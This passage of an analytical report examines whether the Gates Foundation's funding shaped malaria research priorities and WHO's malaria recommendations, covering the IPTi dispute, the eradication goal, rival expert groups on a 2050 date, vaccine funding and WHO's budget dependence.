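The evidence here supports Kochi's charge that the foundation pushed WHO to adopt research it had paid for (claim 2) well. The Consortium had a date for the decision. The foundation was a member of the Consortium and commissioned a rival review while WHO was reconsidering. Cruz and Walt report that WHO felt under pressure from the foundation to move faster than it thought reasonable. A member of the expert group described IPTi to D'Souza as "a real political hot potato", with the researchers, the foundation and people at the top of WHO all pushing. Another interviewee recalled aggression from some researchers and foundation staff, but also "an aggressive push back from WHO".

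The Consortium had reasons besides the foundation's money to push for IPTi. Many members believed that it would save children's lives, and one told Cruz and Walt that for a doctor, "doing nothing can do harm". Universities also gain from influencing policy. LSHTM, whose staff helped run the Consortium, later presented the WHO recommendation as an achievement in a statement for Britain's national assessment of university research, *Intermittent preventive treatment for malaria control*.

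Kochi also feared that this pressure could be dangerous for WHO's policymaking, but in this case WHO resisted it. The expert group refused to recommend IPTi in October 2007. It reversed that decision only in April 2009, after new safety data had arrived, and not in 2008, when frustration in the Consortium was at its peak. The eventual recommendation was limited to certain areas, much like the one from 2006. If the foundation did influence the outcome, the result was a modest policy that came late and that almost no country followed.

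The dispute gives little evidence about whether the foundation's decision-making was closed (claim 3), and more about whether WHO's was. Neither Cruz and Walt nor D'Souza explains how the foundation decided to commission the Institute of Medicine, though the Institute published the names of its committee members and the agenda of its meeting. One interviewee called WHO's handling of IPTi "a bit cloak and dagger", with no clarity about how the process was supposed to work.

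The charge that linked grants made scientists protect each other's work (claim 1) is harder to judge. Consortium members certainly had reason to do this, because they shared one large grant and one goal, and a failed trial at one site could hurt them all. D'Souza reports that papers had to pass an internal review before going to a journal, which some researchers resented. A few said that senior members were hostile to inconclusive results or worries about side effects. One person interviewed by Cruz and Walt wondered whether there was "a party line" in favour of IPTi.

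But the party line, if there was one, didn't stop Consortium researchers from publishing low efficacy figures, including a negative one. The most damaging safety reports came from two trials with German government money. That may show the value of having other funders, but two trials are too few to tell whether the foundation's grantees would have reported such cases more slowly. Kochi's complaint was specifically about reviews of research proposals, whereas both studies concentrate on what happened after the trials began. They don't show who reviewed the Consortium's proposals or what the reviewers stood to gain.

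The interviews also cannot show what reviewers privately thought. Some people told Cruz and Walt that researchers might not speak openly where there was disagreement, or that junior colleagues might be afraid to ask questions, but these were mostly fears about how other people would behave. The Consortium paid for that study, and its interviews began in January 2009, when WHO had still not decided. Anyone who was keeping quiet to protect a grant therefore had the same reason to keep quiet with the interviewers. The people D'Souza interviewed years later had less at stake, but many still worked in a field where the foundation was a major funder. Finding out whether reviewers held back would require comparing their public positions with anonymous opinions recorded at the time, and neither study includes such opinions.

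## Did malaria researchers come to share the foundation's views?

McNeil reported that Kochi's memo raised a broader worry, that the foundation's dominance would stifle the diversity of views among scientists. Malaria eradication is a better test of this worry than IPTi because scientists' private opinions on it are available. The foundation has urged the field to pursue eradication since 2007, and in late 2016 a team of researchers asked thousands of malaria scientists about the chances of achieving it.

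A funder directly controls which questions it pays scientists to study, but has much less control over what they conclude. If a foundation moves its money from research on severe malaria to research on infected mosquitoes, scientists will publish more about mosquitoes, even if none of them has changed their mind. It is more worrying if scientists also stop disagreeing about the answers, because outsiders then lose their best chance of finding out that the field is wrong.

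### The failed campaign and the call of 2007

Controlling malaria means keeping cases down to a level a country finds acceptable. Eliminating it means stopping local transmission in one area, but precautions have to continue because travellers can bring the parasite back. Eradicating it means ending it everywhere for good, so countries can then stop spending money on it.

WHO tried to eradicate malaria between 1955 and 1969, mainly by spraying houses with the insecticide DDT and treating patients. In 1957 President Eisenhower told Congress to expect success in five years. Many countries did eliminate the disease, but WHO never carried out the plan in sub-Saharan Africa, where malaria was worst. *Eradicate Malaria?*, WWARN's copy of a March 2008 New York Times report, reports that Sri Lanka went from one million cases in 1955 to 18 in 1963, cut back its spraying, and had 537,000 cases by 1969.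 After WHO gave up, donors and researchers lost interest, and malaria returned and killed millions.

For decades afterwards, few people in the field talked about eradication. On 17 October 2007, Bill and Melinda Gates called for it at a conference the foundation had convened in Seattle. Melinda Gates acknowledged that the word troubled many experts, but said that any lesser aim was "far too timid a goal for the age we're in" (Gates Foundation, *Malaria Forum*, 2007). Richard Feachem, who ran a health policy group at the University of California, San Francisco, later called the announcement "a shock to the system for the malaria community" (Pambazuka News, *Africa*, 2010).

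Margaret Chan, the head of WHO, endorsed the goal of eradication in Seattle. A Lancet article, summarised in *A new global malaria eradication strategy* (2008), predicted the following May that many organisations would adopt it. Kochi, who worked for Chan, publicly disagreed. He thought that nets, drugs and DDT could cut cases by 90% with enough money, but that the last 10% would be very expensive to remove. Rwanda and Zanzibar had drastically reduced malaria, and their officials were already asking him about money for elimination. He thought they would do better to keep paying for routine control.

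### How the goal changed what scientists studied

In 2008 a group of scientists began the Malaria Eradication Research Agenda, or malERA, a project to list the knowledge and tools that eradication would require. They published the results in 2011 after two years of consultation. Pedro Alonso's *A Research Agenda to Underpin Malaria Eradication* described a "recent paradigm shift" from controlling malaria to interrupting its transmission. The foundation paid for the project, according to the Seattle Times.

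In 2012 the project led to a permanent body, the Malaria Eradication Scientific Alliance, which the Barcelona Institute for Global Health hosts and the foundation has funded. Regina Rabinovich, the former foundation official whom Attaran had called autocratic, was first author of an updated agenda in 2017. In WHO's *Malaria eradication* (2019), an advisory group called malERA "a blueprint" for malaria research and development. So within about a decade, a plan that began with the foundation's money had become the field's standard list of research priorities.

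The change in goal matters because a product can help patients without doing much to stop malaria from spreading. Researchers had been trying for decades to make a vaccine that would prevent illness and death. Eradication also called for a transmission-blocking vaccine. KFF's *Seattle Times Examines How Gates Foundation's Goal To Eradicate Malaria Is Affecting* explains that someone who had received one could still catch malaria, but mosquitoes that bit them could not pass it on. The direct benefit therefore goes to the neighbours of the person vaccinated. The foundation also wanted a pill that would cure malaria and stop its spread. It paid more attention to a relapsing type of malaria, common in Asia and South America, whose parasites can lie dormant and later bring the fever back.

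According to The Pharmaceutical Journal, only a handful of researchers had been working on transmission-blocking vaccines, and the Gateses' announcement was "a shot in the arm" for them. BioSpace's *Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation announce 156 million grant* reports that the foundation later gave $156 million to the Malaria Vaccine Initiative for vaccines that would prevent infection or block transmission. That is a third of the total funding for malaria research in 2007, as counted in the survey by Moran and colleagues, although a grant of that size normally covers several years.

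The foundation was ending its support for research on treating severe infections, which caused most of the estimated 850,000 malaria deaths each year, according to *MALARIA: Gates Foundation Pursuing Malaria Eradication Agenda* (2010), a summary of the same Seattle Times article. David Brandling-Bennett, who led the foundation's malaria programme, confirmed the change, saying, "In a general sense, we are focusing on prevention rather than treatment." He argued that new drugs and vaccines could take a decade or more to develop, so researchers had to start early even if eradication was 40 years away.

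Brian Greenwood of LSHTM objected in the same article that "we have to be careful not to put all our eggs in that basket". Greenwood had directed the Gates Malaria Partnership, a large foundation-funded programme at the school, so a scientist with close ties to the foundation was willing to criticise its strategy to a newspaper in its home city. Priya Shetty reported from a malaria conference in Nairobi that some researchers feared eradication would draw funds away from basic control measures.

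*That was then but this is now* (2010), a review in Science, notes that earlier work on drugs and vaccines had concentrated on the parasite's blood stage, which causes the illness, and mainly on the deadliest species. The foundation's new priorities gave scientists more to study by funding work on other stages and species, but patients with severe malaria lost out if nobody else paid for the research the foundation dropped. None of these accounts measures how much work on severe malaria stopped, or how many laboratories changed subject to follow the money.

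### What researchers said in public and in private

The New York Times report of March 2008 contains the clearest example of self-censorship in this case. A week after the Gateses' announcement, the head of an organisation that the foundation financed joked to a small audience that eradication was "the new marching order" and advised them, "Go along with it if you want to get funded." He added that the goal was workable only with a date like 2050, far enough away that nobody in the room would be held accountable for it. When the reporter asked him about these remarks, he asked not to be quoted. In later forums he repeatedly said that eradication was his organisation's goal.

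The reporter also wrote that people debated eradication more in the hallways of conferences than in public, because some scientists feared that enthusiasm for it had become compulsory. Rabinovich denied that the foundation's decisions depended on whether people agreed with Bill and Melinda Gates. She may well have been right about how the foundation chose its grants. But people who believe they must agree to get funding will act on that belief whether or not it is true, as this man evidently did.

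But he was an administrator who had to keep an organisation running, and many scientists with less to lose publicly took the opposite view. In the same newspaper report, Clive Shiff of Johns Hopkins University, who had fought malaria in Africa in the 1950s, called eradication "a pipe dream" unless the continent could end its poverty and conflicts. Awash Teklehaimanot of Columbia University feared that high expectations would end in frustration, and suggested waiting 10 or 15 years. Lines, Schapira and Smith argued in the BMJ that even elimination was still not feasible in most countries with malaria (*Tackling malaria today*, 2008). In 2010 the BBC reported that an international team had written in The Lancet that some countries, particularly in sub-Saharan Africa, might do better to pursue control (Bowdler, *MALARIA: Experts say efforts to beat malaria may backfire*, 2010).

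Objectors who speak to newspapers may not be typical of malaria researchers. *Researchers' perceptions of malaria eradication* (Brew, Pradhan and colleagues, 2020) reports a broader email survey, from December 2016 and January 2017, of researchers who had been first author on a malaria paper since 2010. The 884 respondents were asked how likely eradication was within 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 years, and how many years it would take.

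Of the 825 who gave a number of years, 616 said 50 or more. Some may have picked 50 as a round number because the survey's other questions went no further, so these answers don't establish that three-quarters ruled out eradication within half a century. The estimates of likelihood are more informative. After the team adjusted for who had replied, the average estimate was about 10% within 10 years and 30% within 30, or roughly one percentage point per year. At that rate, the average researcher gave eradication by 2050, then 33 years away, about a one-in-three chance.

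Only 11% of those invited took part, which is a serious weakness. The results probably overstate researchers' optimism, because those who did not reply had more than twice as many citations on average as those who did, and among those who replied, the most cited were the most pessimistic.

The comments show no sign of a party line. Some respondents thought the tools for eradication already existed and only politics stood in the way, while others thought it would take a "game-changing innovation". One epidemiologist called the idea "absurd". Many respondents were blunt even though they had to give their names and email addresses to a team partly based at the Barcelona institute that hosts the eradication alliance.

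Even so, the survey can't rule out that funding affected what people said elsewhere. Brew and colleagues did not ask who paid for the respondents' research, so their results can't show whether the foundation's grantees answered differently from other researchers.

A year after the survey, Chen, Cooney and colleagues (2018) wrote in *The Lancet Commission on malaria eradication* that the malaria community was "reaching consensus that eradication is the only acceptable end goal". A researcher can hold that view and still put the chance of success by 2050 at one in three, but a health minister who read about a consensus on eradication would probably not guess that the chance was that low.

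### Two expert groups disagree about a date

Chen and colleagues introduced a commission of 26 experts that The Lancet had set up under Feachem to work out how the world could eradicate malaria. WHO's own Strategic Advisory Group on Malaria Eradication had been working since 2016. The two groups reported within about two weeks of each other, in August and September 2019, and reached different conclusions.

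| | WHO's advisory group | Lancet commission |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | WHO, with support from the Gates Foundation | Gates Foundation |
| Malaria in 2050 with current tools | 11 million cases in Africa | Pockets across equatorial Africa, almost none elsewhere |
| Target date | None yet | 2050 |
| Extra cost | Too early to estimate | $2 billion a year |
| Likely effect of a date on donors | Fatigue if the world misses it | Encouragement |

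WHO's group and the commission had people in common as well as a funder. Feachem headed the commission and belonged to WHO's group. Peter Gething of Oxford University produced WHO's estimate of 11 million cases, and his team also made the commission's malaria maps. Seven people whom WHO thanked for substantial contributions also co-wrote the commission's report.

So the commission and WHO's group agreed about what current tools could do. In *Q&A* (Ravelo 2019), Feachem denied that there was a contradiction, saying the commission had made a similar forecast and then asked how to "bend the curve" with new technology, better management and more money. The commission wanted $2 billion a year on top of the $4.3 billion that donors and governments already spent, with three-quarters of the increase coming from countries that had malaria. WHO's group thought it impossible to set a date or a price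 for a plan that relied on tools not yet invented.

They also disagreed about how donors behave. Feachem argued that an open-ended goal leaves donors feeling that the effort will go on forever. Alonso, who had done the most to write the eradication research agenda as leader of malERA, was by then director of WHO's malaria department. In Ravelo's *Is it still too soon to assign an end date for malaria?* (2019), he warned that dates without evidence could cause frustration and backlash, as they had after the campaign of the 1950s and 1960s. He said it was time to move away from "high advocacy, inspirational declarations", and he declined to promise eradication by the date that the foundation-funded commission wanted.

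WHO's position seems stronger on the evidence available in 2019. Feachem was already hoping for 2050 in a 2008 New York Times report, eleven years before his commission published its analysis, so the date did not come from the analysis. He also told Ravelo that the world could move the date to 2055 if progress was slow, so it was more an aspiration than a forecast. In his favour, he proposed milestones starting in 2025, so that people would have to answer for slow progress long before 2050.

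The foundation was much closer to the commission than to WHO's group. Feachem, Chen and colleagues (2019) disclose in *Malaria eradication within a generation* that Feachem, Gething and one other commissioner were partly paid from the foundation's grant, and that another member, Bruno Moonen, was the foundation's deputy director for malaria. They also mention that the foundation's co-chairs had called eradication the only equitable goal for malaria. WHO's group had links to the foundation too, but it worked for an agency that remembered the failure of 1969 and would get much of the blame for another.

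The commission reached the conclusion the foundation hoped for, but nobody had to change their mind to please the foundation. Before the commission existed, Feachem already believed malaria could be eradicated by 2050. By paying for a commission he led, the foundation helped make his view more prominent.

The members of WHO's group also disagreed among themselves. In a footnote to the summary, WHO says that one member, whom it doesn't name, thought the time had come to commit to a date. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, Chan's successor as head of WHO, answered the commission in The Lancet. He said he would be thrilled to see malaria eradicated even before 2050, but that "currently available tools and approaches" would not do it by then, according to Technology Networks' *Malaria can and should be eradicated within a generation*.

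### A dispute over how many people malaria kills

Another open quarrel began at the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington in Seattle, the $105 million institute that had prompted the complaint about the foundation "creating its own W.H.O." In February 2012 its director, Christopher Murray, and his colleagues estimated in The Lancet that malaria had killed 1.24 million people in 2010. WHO's estimate for that year was 655,000.

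Both were estimates because few people in the worst-affected African countries die with a doctor present to certify the cause. Researchers instead use verbal autopsies, which means interviewing relatives about the dead person's symptoms and assigning a likely cause. Murray's team used these interviews for all ages, and also counted a share of the deaths with vague recorded causes as malaria deaths. For the African countries with the most malaria, WHO used verbal autopsies mainly for young children. It estimated deaths among older people from the intensity of transmission, assuming that most adults there have built up some immunity.

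About three-quarters of the gap between the two estimates of malaria deaths concerned people aged five and over. Murray's team estimated 524,000 deaths in that group, and WHO about 90,000. WHO stood by its figure, and critics of the higher estimate pointed out that relatives cannot easily tell malaria from other fevers. But WHO's assumption about adult immunity was also hard to check without blood tests from people who had died.

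A higher death toll strengthens the argument for spending money on malaria, and Murray and his colleagues did call for more donor support to reach elimination and eradication, which the foundation would have welcomed. But the higher figure also made eradication look less likely, because it meant there was further to go than people had thought. In any case, specialists in counting deaths argued about the methods in public, and WHO did not adopt the number from the foundation's institute.

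### The foundation and the field part ways on a vaccine

The foundation spent many years and more than $200 million helping to develop RTS,S, a vaccine made by the drug company GSK, but never regarded it as enough. The foundation's *Malaria strategy* backed licensing RTS,S but said that eradication would need a second-generation vaccine that worked better and blocked transmission. In 2019, Alonso put the efficacy of RTS,S at 40%.

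In October 2021, WHO recommended the malaria vaccine RTS,S for African children. In July 2022, the Associated Press reported that the foundation would not pay for its rollout. Philip Welkhoff, the foundation's malaria director and a former member of WHO's eradication group, said the vaccine was less effective than the foundation would like and that the foundation preferred to spend the money on other things.

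WHO and the malaria countries went ahead with the vaccine, with money from Gavi, the international vaccine fund. If they had simply followed the foundation, the vaccine would have stalled. Gavi is a weak example of an independent funder, since the foundation is one of its largest donors, but the two reached different decisions about the vaccine.

Oxford University meanwhile developed a second vaccine, R21, which resembles RTS,S and costs less. Its trials had other backers, including the Wellcome Trust, a European public partnership for clinical trials, and the Serum Institute of India, which makes it. WHO recommended R21 in October 2023. Both vaccines cut malaria cases by about half in the year after vaccination, and 25 African countries had introduced malaria vaccination by April 2026, according to allAfrica's *Tanzania*. Hospital admissions for severe malaria fell by 32% in Ghana, Kenya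 and Malawi, where 62% to 66% of eligible children got at least three doses of RTS,S.

The foundation had respectable reasons for withdrawing. A vaccine that prevents half of cases may be worse value for money than nets or preventive drugs, and having already spent $200 million on it would not justify spending more. But R21 also shows why it helps to have other funders, who could back a similar vaccine without first persuading the foundation. Both vaccines protect the child who receives them, which was the older aim of malaria vaccine research. Vaccines designed to stop mosquitoes from spreading the parasite are still experimental, almost two decades after the call for eradication.

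### Malaria in the latest figures

WHO's *World malaria report 2025* (2025) estimates that there were 282 million malaria cases and 610,000 deaths worldwide in 2024. Deaths rose from 598,000 in 2023, and cases rose by about 9 million, according to The ICIR's *Nigeria leads as global malaria deaths rise to 610,000* (2026). Funding was $3.9 billion in 2024, less than half the target for 2025 and $2.4 billion short of the yearly total that Feachem's commission had asked for. Parasites are becoming resistant to the main drugs and mosquitoes to the main insecticides.

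WHO has certified 47 countries as free of malaria, and its *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025) credits newer nets, vaccines and other tools with preventing about 170 million cases in 2024. But eradication by 2050 looks less likely than it did in 2019. Africa had about 265 million cases in 2024, and cases there would have to fall by about 12% a year just to reach the 11 million that remained in 2050 in Gething's model. Even from 2000 to 2015, a period of good progress, global cases fell by less than 2% a year, according to WHO's figures at the time.

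This evidence fits the view that the foundation redirected malaria research much better than the view that it silenced researchers. The foundation announced a new goal, paid for a matching research plan and dropped work that did not serve the goal, and its own officials said so. The disagreements over scientists' conclusions look mostly like ordinary dispute. Researchers and institutions it funded disagreed with it, or with each other, under their own names about the 2050 date, the death toll and the strategy.

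The exception is the goal of eradication itself. In 2008 WHO's malaria chief told a newspaper that aiming for eradication did harm. By 2019, WHO's advisory group wrote that "eradication must remain the global vision", and the two expert groups disagreed only about when to commit to a date. Some researchers in the survey still thought the goal was a mistake, but neither expert group recommended dropping it. One explanation is the foundation's influence. Another is progress against the disease. Malaria deaths halved between 2000 and 2015 on WHO's figures, and ten countries had been certified malaria-free since 2010, after two decades in which none were. This progress would have made many sceptics more hopeful, whoever funded them.

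## Did WHO's malaria advice stay independent of the foundation?

Kochi also claimed that the foundation wanted WHO to base its recommendations on research the foundation had paid for. Those recommendations matter a great deal to poor countries because the Global Fund, which finances their malaria drugs and tests, usually pays only for products WHO has approved.

A funder could affect WHO's findings, so that WHO rates a treatment as better than its trials show. It could also affect WHO's priorities, so that WHO answers some questions promptly and leaves others for years. There is little sign that the foundation has changed WHO's findings on malaria since 2008. There is better evidence that donors' money affects WHO's priorities, but it comes mostly from interviews, and nobody has measured the effect.

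### How WHO makes a malaria recommendation

*Evidence uptake is only part of the process* (Ruwanpura, Peeters Grietens and colleagues, 2024) describes the current procedure. The last column of the table is inferred from that procedure and lists points where a funder could have influence, not things a funder is known to have done.

| Step | Who does it | How a funder could affect it |
|---|---|---|
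| Choosing a topic | WHO's malaria department | By paying for staff or projects on that topic |
| Framing the question | A steering group, then a panel of outside experts | Through experts who depend on its grants |
| Summarising the evidence | A review team that WHO appoints | By having paid for some trials and not others |
| Drafting the recommendation | The panel of outside experts | Through experts who depend on its grants |
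| Peer review | Other outside experts, often from WHO's standing malaria committee | Through experts who depend on its grants |
| Final approval | WHO's Guideline Review Committee | Hardly at all |

The question has to specify the patients, the treatment, the alternative and the outcomes that count, and these choices can decide the answer. IPTi cut malaria cases by 30% but had no significant effect on deaths, so it looks useful if the outcome is cases and much less useful if the outcome is deaths.

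The experts then fill in a standard table covering the quality of the evidence, benefits and harms, cost, fairness and feasibility, and make a strong or conditional recommendation. The rules for assessing evidence are strictest for randomised trials. Nobody has defined how to assess studies of feasibility, so the panel has to use its own judgement there, and it matters more who is on it.

The choice of topic looks like the easiest step for a funder to influence. None of the people Ruwanpura and colleagues interviewed knew of an agreed method for ranking topics. The department decides what is urgent and when to convene a panel, and some interviewees conceded that senior staff could delay a guideline. WHO staff said a guideline takes 6 to 18 months, while outsiders said it can take up to seven years. A funder that could get a topic considered sooner would therefore gain a lot without influencing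 the evidence.

### The committee WHO created after the dispute

According to D'Souza and Parkhurst, the dispute over IPTi helped persuade WHO to change how it took advice. Recommendations had previously passed through three committees in turn. In 2012 WHO put a single body in charge, the Malaria Policy Advisory Committee, since renamed the Malaria Policy Advisory Group.

*Strengthening the policy setting process for global malaria control and elimination* (D'Souza and Newman, 2012) is the fullest account of the reform, which both writers worked on. Newman was the department's director and a former member of the IPTi Consortium. D'Souza worked part-time for the new committee's secretariat.

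A small group of malaria experts met in Geneva in March 2011 and proposed a committee modelled on the one that advises WHO on vaccines. WHO took comments from 50 outside parties, then invited nominations and received 100 applications. A panel that included "key partner organizations" chose 15 members, and WHO's director general appointed them. D'Souza and Newman do not name the partners, so it is unclear whether the foundation helped choose the members.

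Members serve for three years and can be reappointed once. They meet twice a year, advise on research priorities as well as policy, and decide by consensus. If they cannot agree, the chair reports both the majority and the minority view.

Donors may attend the open sessions, where most of the discussion takes place. They can speak only if the chair asks them to, and they have no part in drafting recommendations. These rules are a clear improvement on the IPTi Policy Platform, which belonged jointly to WHO and the researchers whose treatment was under review.

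The members decide on their recommendations in private, to protect the committee from "pressure and undue influence", and WHO publishes the minutes afterwards. Members can more easily vote against a donor's favourite product when the donor's staff are out of the room, but outsiders can't see whether a member with a foundation grant argued for that product.

To address conflicts of interest, WHO promised to publish a register of members' interests on its website. D'Souza and Newman mention no limit on how many members may depend on the same funder, and no rule about when a member must step aside. Stuckler and colleagues point out that disclosure is an essential first step, but that some conflicts remain irreconcilable even when disclosed. A register also works best when conflicted members are easy to replace, which they may not be in a small specialty with one large funder.

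### Who sat on the committee

A published count of how many committee members held foundation grants is hard to find, and the committee's own reports don't include one. *Malaria Policy Advisory Committee to the WHO* (Abdulla, Alonso and colleagues), the report of the March 2013 meeting, lists all 15 members and states that its authors have no competing interests.

At least two of the 15 had led programmes the foundation funded. Pedro Alonso had led malERA, the project that drew up the eradication research agenda, and Brian Greenwood had directed the Gates Malaria Partnership. Both connections were public, but the declaration did not mention them. A scientist might reasonably think that a charity's grant to a university is not a competing interest, though it could well be one under the broader definition in the Roll Back Malaria guidelines.

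WHO advisers in another field have since made fuller declarations. In the *Report from the World Health Organization's Immunization and Vaccines-related Implementation Research Advisory Committee*, on a September 2025 meeting, four authors state that the Gates Foundation supports them. That committee deals with vaccines, so its figures can't be used for the malaria committee, but similar statements from malaria advisers would make the missing count easy to produce.

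The malaria committee included people who were sceptical of the foundation's goals. Allan Schapira, another member, had co-written the BMJ article that doubted elimination was feasible in most countries, and Greenwood had publicly criticised the focus on eradication.

The *Inaugural meeting of the malaria policy advisory committee to the WHO* (2012) reports that members approved SMC, the seasonal treatment for young children, but asked why the evidence review had left out earlier studies of seasonal prevention. They also wanted WHO to explain that the treatment might shift some malaria to later ages. They were unenthusiastic about killing mosquito larvae in rural Africa, although several African governments were planning to expand it.

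They also strongly endorsed a proposal from WHO's malaria department for a separate group to examine methods of estimating malaria cases and deaths, the subject of the public quarrel with Murray's institute. The group was to have "clear independence" and to include people from outside malaria research, who are less likely to depend on the field's main funder.

The committee urged manufacturers to develop diagnostic tests for places with little malaria, which malERA had also called for. There are good medical reasons to want such tests, because they help find the last cases in a country. Still, malERA's agenda was written with the foundation's money, and it had reached WHO's new committee by the committee's first meeting.

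### What people close to the process said about donors

Ruwanpura and colleagues studied how WHO makes recommendations on vivax malaria, which can relapse. Two drugs, primaquine and tafenoquine, clear the dormant parasites from the liver. Both can destroy red blood cells in people deficient in the enzyme G6PD, so WHO recommends testing patients first.

The researchers held 43 interviews with 36 people between December 2020 and December 2022. They spoke to WHO staff, funders, drug companies, researchers and policy experts, and identified them only by number and by whether they worked for WHO.

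One interviewee from outside WHO said a single philanthropic organisation paid for more than half of the malaria department's operating budget. The study does not name the organisation, though the Gates Foundation is the obvious candidate. An interviewee's figure is less reliable than one from WHO's accounts, but other interviewees also described a close financial relationship. Two WHO employees said the donor paid for key posts at headquarters and in regional offices. One of them added that the department met the donor regularly to review the department's activities and reported on how it used its resources.

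People inside and outside WHO, including some from donor organisations, said that donors had no direct influence on policy decisions. The study reports no case in which a donor changed a recommendation. However, the main supporting quotation comes from the same outsider, who said it would be "completely wrong" for one agency to drive the department's priorities. That is an opinion about what should happen, so it is weak evidence that donors had no direct influence.

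The most specific account of influence came from a WHO employee, who said a donor can influence the organization's work without asking to. If a donor gives money for specific projects, the employee said, "in a way, you are defining the tune". The employee was criticizing how their own department was funded, which makes the account more credible than a denial from someone with a stake in the arrangement. But it is one person's view, and the employee gave no example of a topic that WHO took up or dropped as a result.

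Others told Ruwanpura and colleagues that the advisory group acted as a filter against excessive donor influence. How well it does this depends on whether its own members are independent of the donor, so the missing count matters.

Some of the department's donors also fund new products and research at an earlier stage. According to the study, this can speed up policy because WHO then gets the right data in the right format. Even without lobbying, a careful committee will approve a treatment with a rich backer sooner, because its file is complete and the files of treatments without one have gaps.

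The vivax guidelines are weak evidence that a donor hurried WHO. The foundation had been particularly interested in relapsing malaria since its call for eradication. Yet two large trials of shorter, higher-dose primaquine courses appeared in 2019, and WHO did not issue new recommendations until November 2022. American regulators approved tafenoquine in 2018, but WHO staff were still holding back when interviewed because no suitable G6PD test was ready for use in clinics. Brazil went ahead with the drug and a new test without waiting for WHO.

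Some of the delay came from Covid and the need to coordinate with the WHO unit that checks products. The study's complaints of slowness also warrant some caution, because its last author, Kamala Thriemer, co-authored one of the 2019 primaquine trials and so had been waiting for WHO herself.

### Where the foundation's grants to WHO went

*Who's leading WHO?*, a 2025 study in BMJ Global Health, covers everything the foundation gave WHO, not just money for malaria. The researchers, from Queen Mary University of London, went through more than 36,000 grants listed on the foundation's website, according to CIDRAP's *WHO too reliant on funding from donor organizations, paper argues*. They picked out the grants to WHO between 2000 and 2024 and sorted them by disease, health issue and activity. They reported no external funding for the study.

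They found 640 grants worth $5.5 billion. The journal's publisher, BMJ Group, gives these amounts:

| Purpose | Amount | Share of the foundation's grants to WHO |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious diseases, including polio | $4.5 billion | over 80% |
| Polio | $3.2 billion | almost 60% |
| Vaccine programmes and related projects | $2.9 billion | over half |
| Strengthening health systems | $37.4 million | 0.7% |
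| Water and sanitation | $11.8 million | 0.2% |

The categories overlap because much polio work is vaccination. Less than 1% went to non-communicable diseases such as cancer and heart disease, which cause 74% of deaths worldwide.

The summary gives no figure for malaria. Subtracting polio from infectious diseases leaves about $1.3 billion, or roughly $50 million a year, for malaria, tuberculosis, HIV and all the others. Malaria must therefore have been a small part of what the foundation gave WHO. The foundation could still have paid for half of the malaria department, because a modest grant can cover much of a small department's budget. The foundation supplied 9.5% of WHO's total revenue between 2010 and 2023.

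The paper concludes that such grants skew WHO's priorities. It has good evidence that the foundation's money was unevenly spread, but the grants' effect on WHO depends on what WHO would have done without them. WHO's member states committed themselves to eradicating polio in 1988, before the Gates Foundation existed, so the largest item on the list was already WHO's own goal. A donor can also pay for polio without reducing other work if WHO moves its own money to neglected subjects.

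In practice WHO can move little of its money between programmes. About nine-tenths of its income is voluntary, and donors earmark almost all of that. The skew is therefore probably real, though a list of grants can't show how large it is. The list would also miss any foundation money that reached WHO through another organisation.

### Priorities and findings

Grant totals can show something about priorities but very little about findings. A committee may spend most of its time on products that a donor cares about and still reject the bad ones. To detect bias in the findings, someone would have to compare verdicts on equally good products that did and didn't have the foundation's backing.

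The known cases mostly support WHO's independence. Its experts refused to recommend IPTi in 2007, despite pressure from the foundation, and its advisory group declined in 2019 to set a date for eradication. If the foundation's funding had determined WHO's advice, WHO would have made neither decision. But two refusals are not a representative sample, and people remember open conflicts better than easy approvals.

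A bias in priorities is harder to detect because it leaves no refused recommendation as evidence. Stuckler and colleagues draw on the political theorist Steven Lukes, who argued that power includes shaping what people want and keeping some matters off the agenda. If WHO never convenes a panel on a neglected treatment, there are no minutes to check for the donor's influence.

Researchers could still measure part of it by comparing how long WHO took to consider each new malaria product after its main trial, for products the foundation had backed and for the rest. They would have to allow for the strength of the evidence. For example, WHO approved SMC quickly, and the foundation had funded many of the studies behind it, but SMC was also much more effective than IPTi.

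### Who left the gap

WHO's member states share responsibility for its dependence on the foundation. They pay fees according to their wealth and population, and according to the BMJ Global Health study, these fees have not kept up with WHO's needs for four decades. WHO must therefore rely on donors. One person told Ruwanpura and colleagues that governments kept adding priorities without adding resources, while asking WHO to be leaner and faster.

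Without the foundation, WHO's malaria department might have been half the size, with fewer people to review evidence of any kind. This is a good argument against the claim that the foundation seized control of WHO. But it doesn't make the department's advice more independent, because a donor that fills a funding gap still chooses which part of it to fill.

Governments are not necessarily safer as dominant funders. The United States provided about half the money for WHO's tuberculosis programmes and 75% of the funding for its work on HIV and sexually transmitted diseases, according to Swissinfo's *How funding cuts shook up the World Health Organization*. It gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave WHO and officially left on 22 January 2026, according to The Business Times' *WHO cuts appeal for health emergencies by a third to US$1 billion* (2026). It had not paid its fees of about $260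 million for 2024 and 2025.

WHO cut its base budget for 2026–2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion and its headquarters departments from 76 to 34, according to *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (林, 2026), an October report in the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk. Swissinfo reported that staff numbers were projected to fall 22%, from 9,401 in January 2025 to 7,360 in June 2026. WHO's director general, Tedros, told member states in May 2026 that he expected 90% of the smaller base budget to be funded, but that the rest would be hard to raise.

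The departure of the United States, which had supplied nearly a fifth of WHO's budget, has left the Gates Foundation as the agency's largest single funder. If every remaining funder gave the same as before, the foundation's share would rise from 9.5% to about 12%, which is still far from making WHO a single-funder agency. The malaria department's situation could be different, because most of its remaining money came from member states. If they have cut their support, the philanthropic share of the department's funding is now higher than the one reported to Ruwanpura and colleagues.

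Tedros wants membership fees to eventually cover half of WHO's budget. In February 2026 he told the executive board that WHO should no longer be "a contractor to the biggest donors", according to Free Malaysia Today's *WHO chief says turmoil creates chance for reset* (2026). Fees would help because WHO could spend them on topics that no donor had chosen. Pledges on top of the fees are less dependable. In May 2025 China promised $500 million over five years, and 17 months later 林 reported that there was no record of any payment.

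## How can one funder produce agreement without anyone lying?

The WHO employee who spoke to Ruwanpura and colleagues described a donor that had influence without giving orders. A funder can affect what a whole field believes in a similarly indirect way, even if everyone in it is sincere. The result is a funder-shaped consensus, meaning agreement that exists partly because of who got funded and not only because of the evidence.

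Agreement can arise in four ways. The funder may pick researchers who already share its view. Researchers may make the same mistakes because they learned from the same sources. People with doubts may keep them private. Reviewers may have a stake in the work they judge. More than one of these can happen at once, but an observer with the right records could tell them apart.

### Selection: nobody changes their mind

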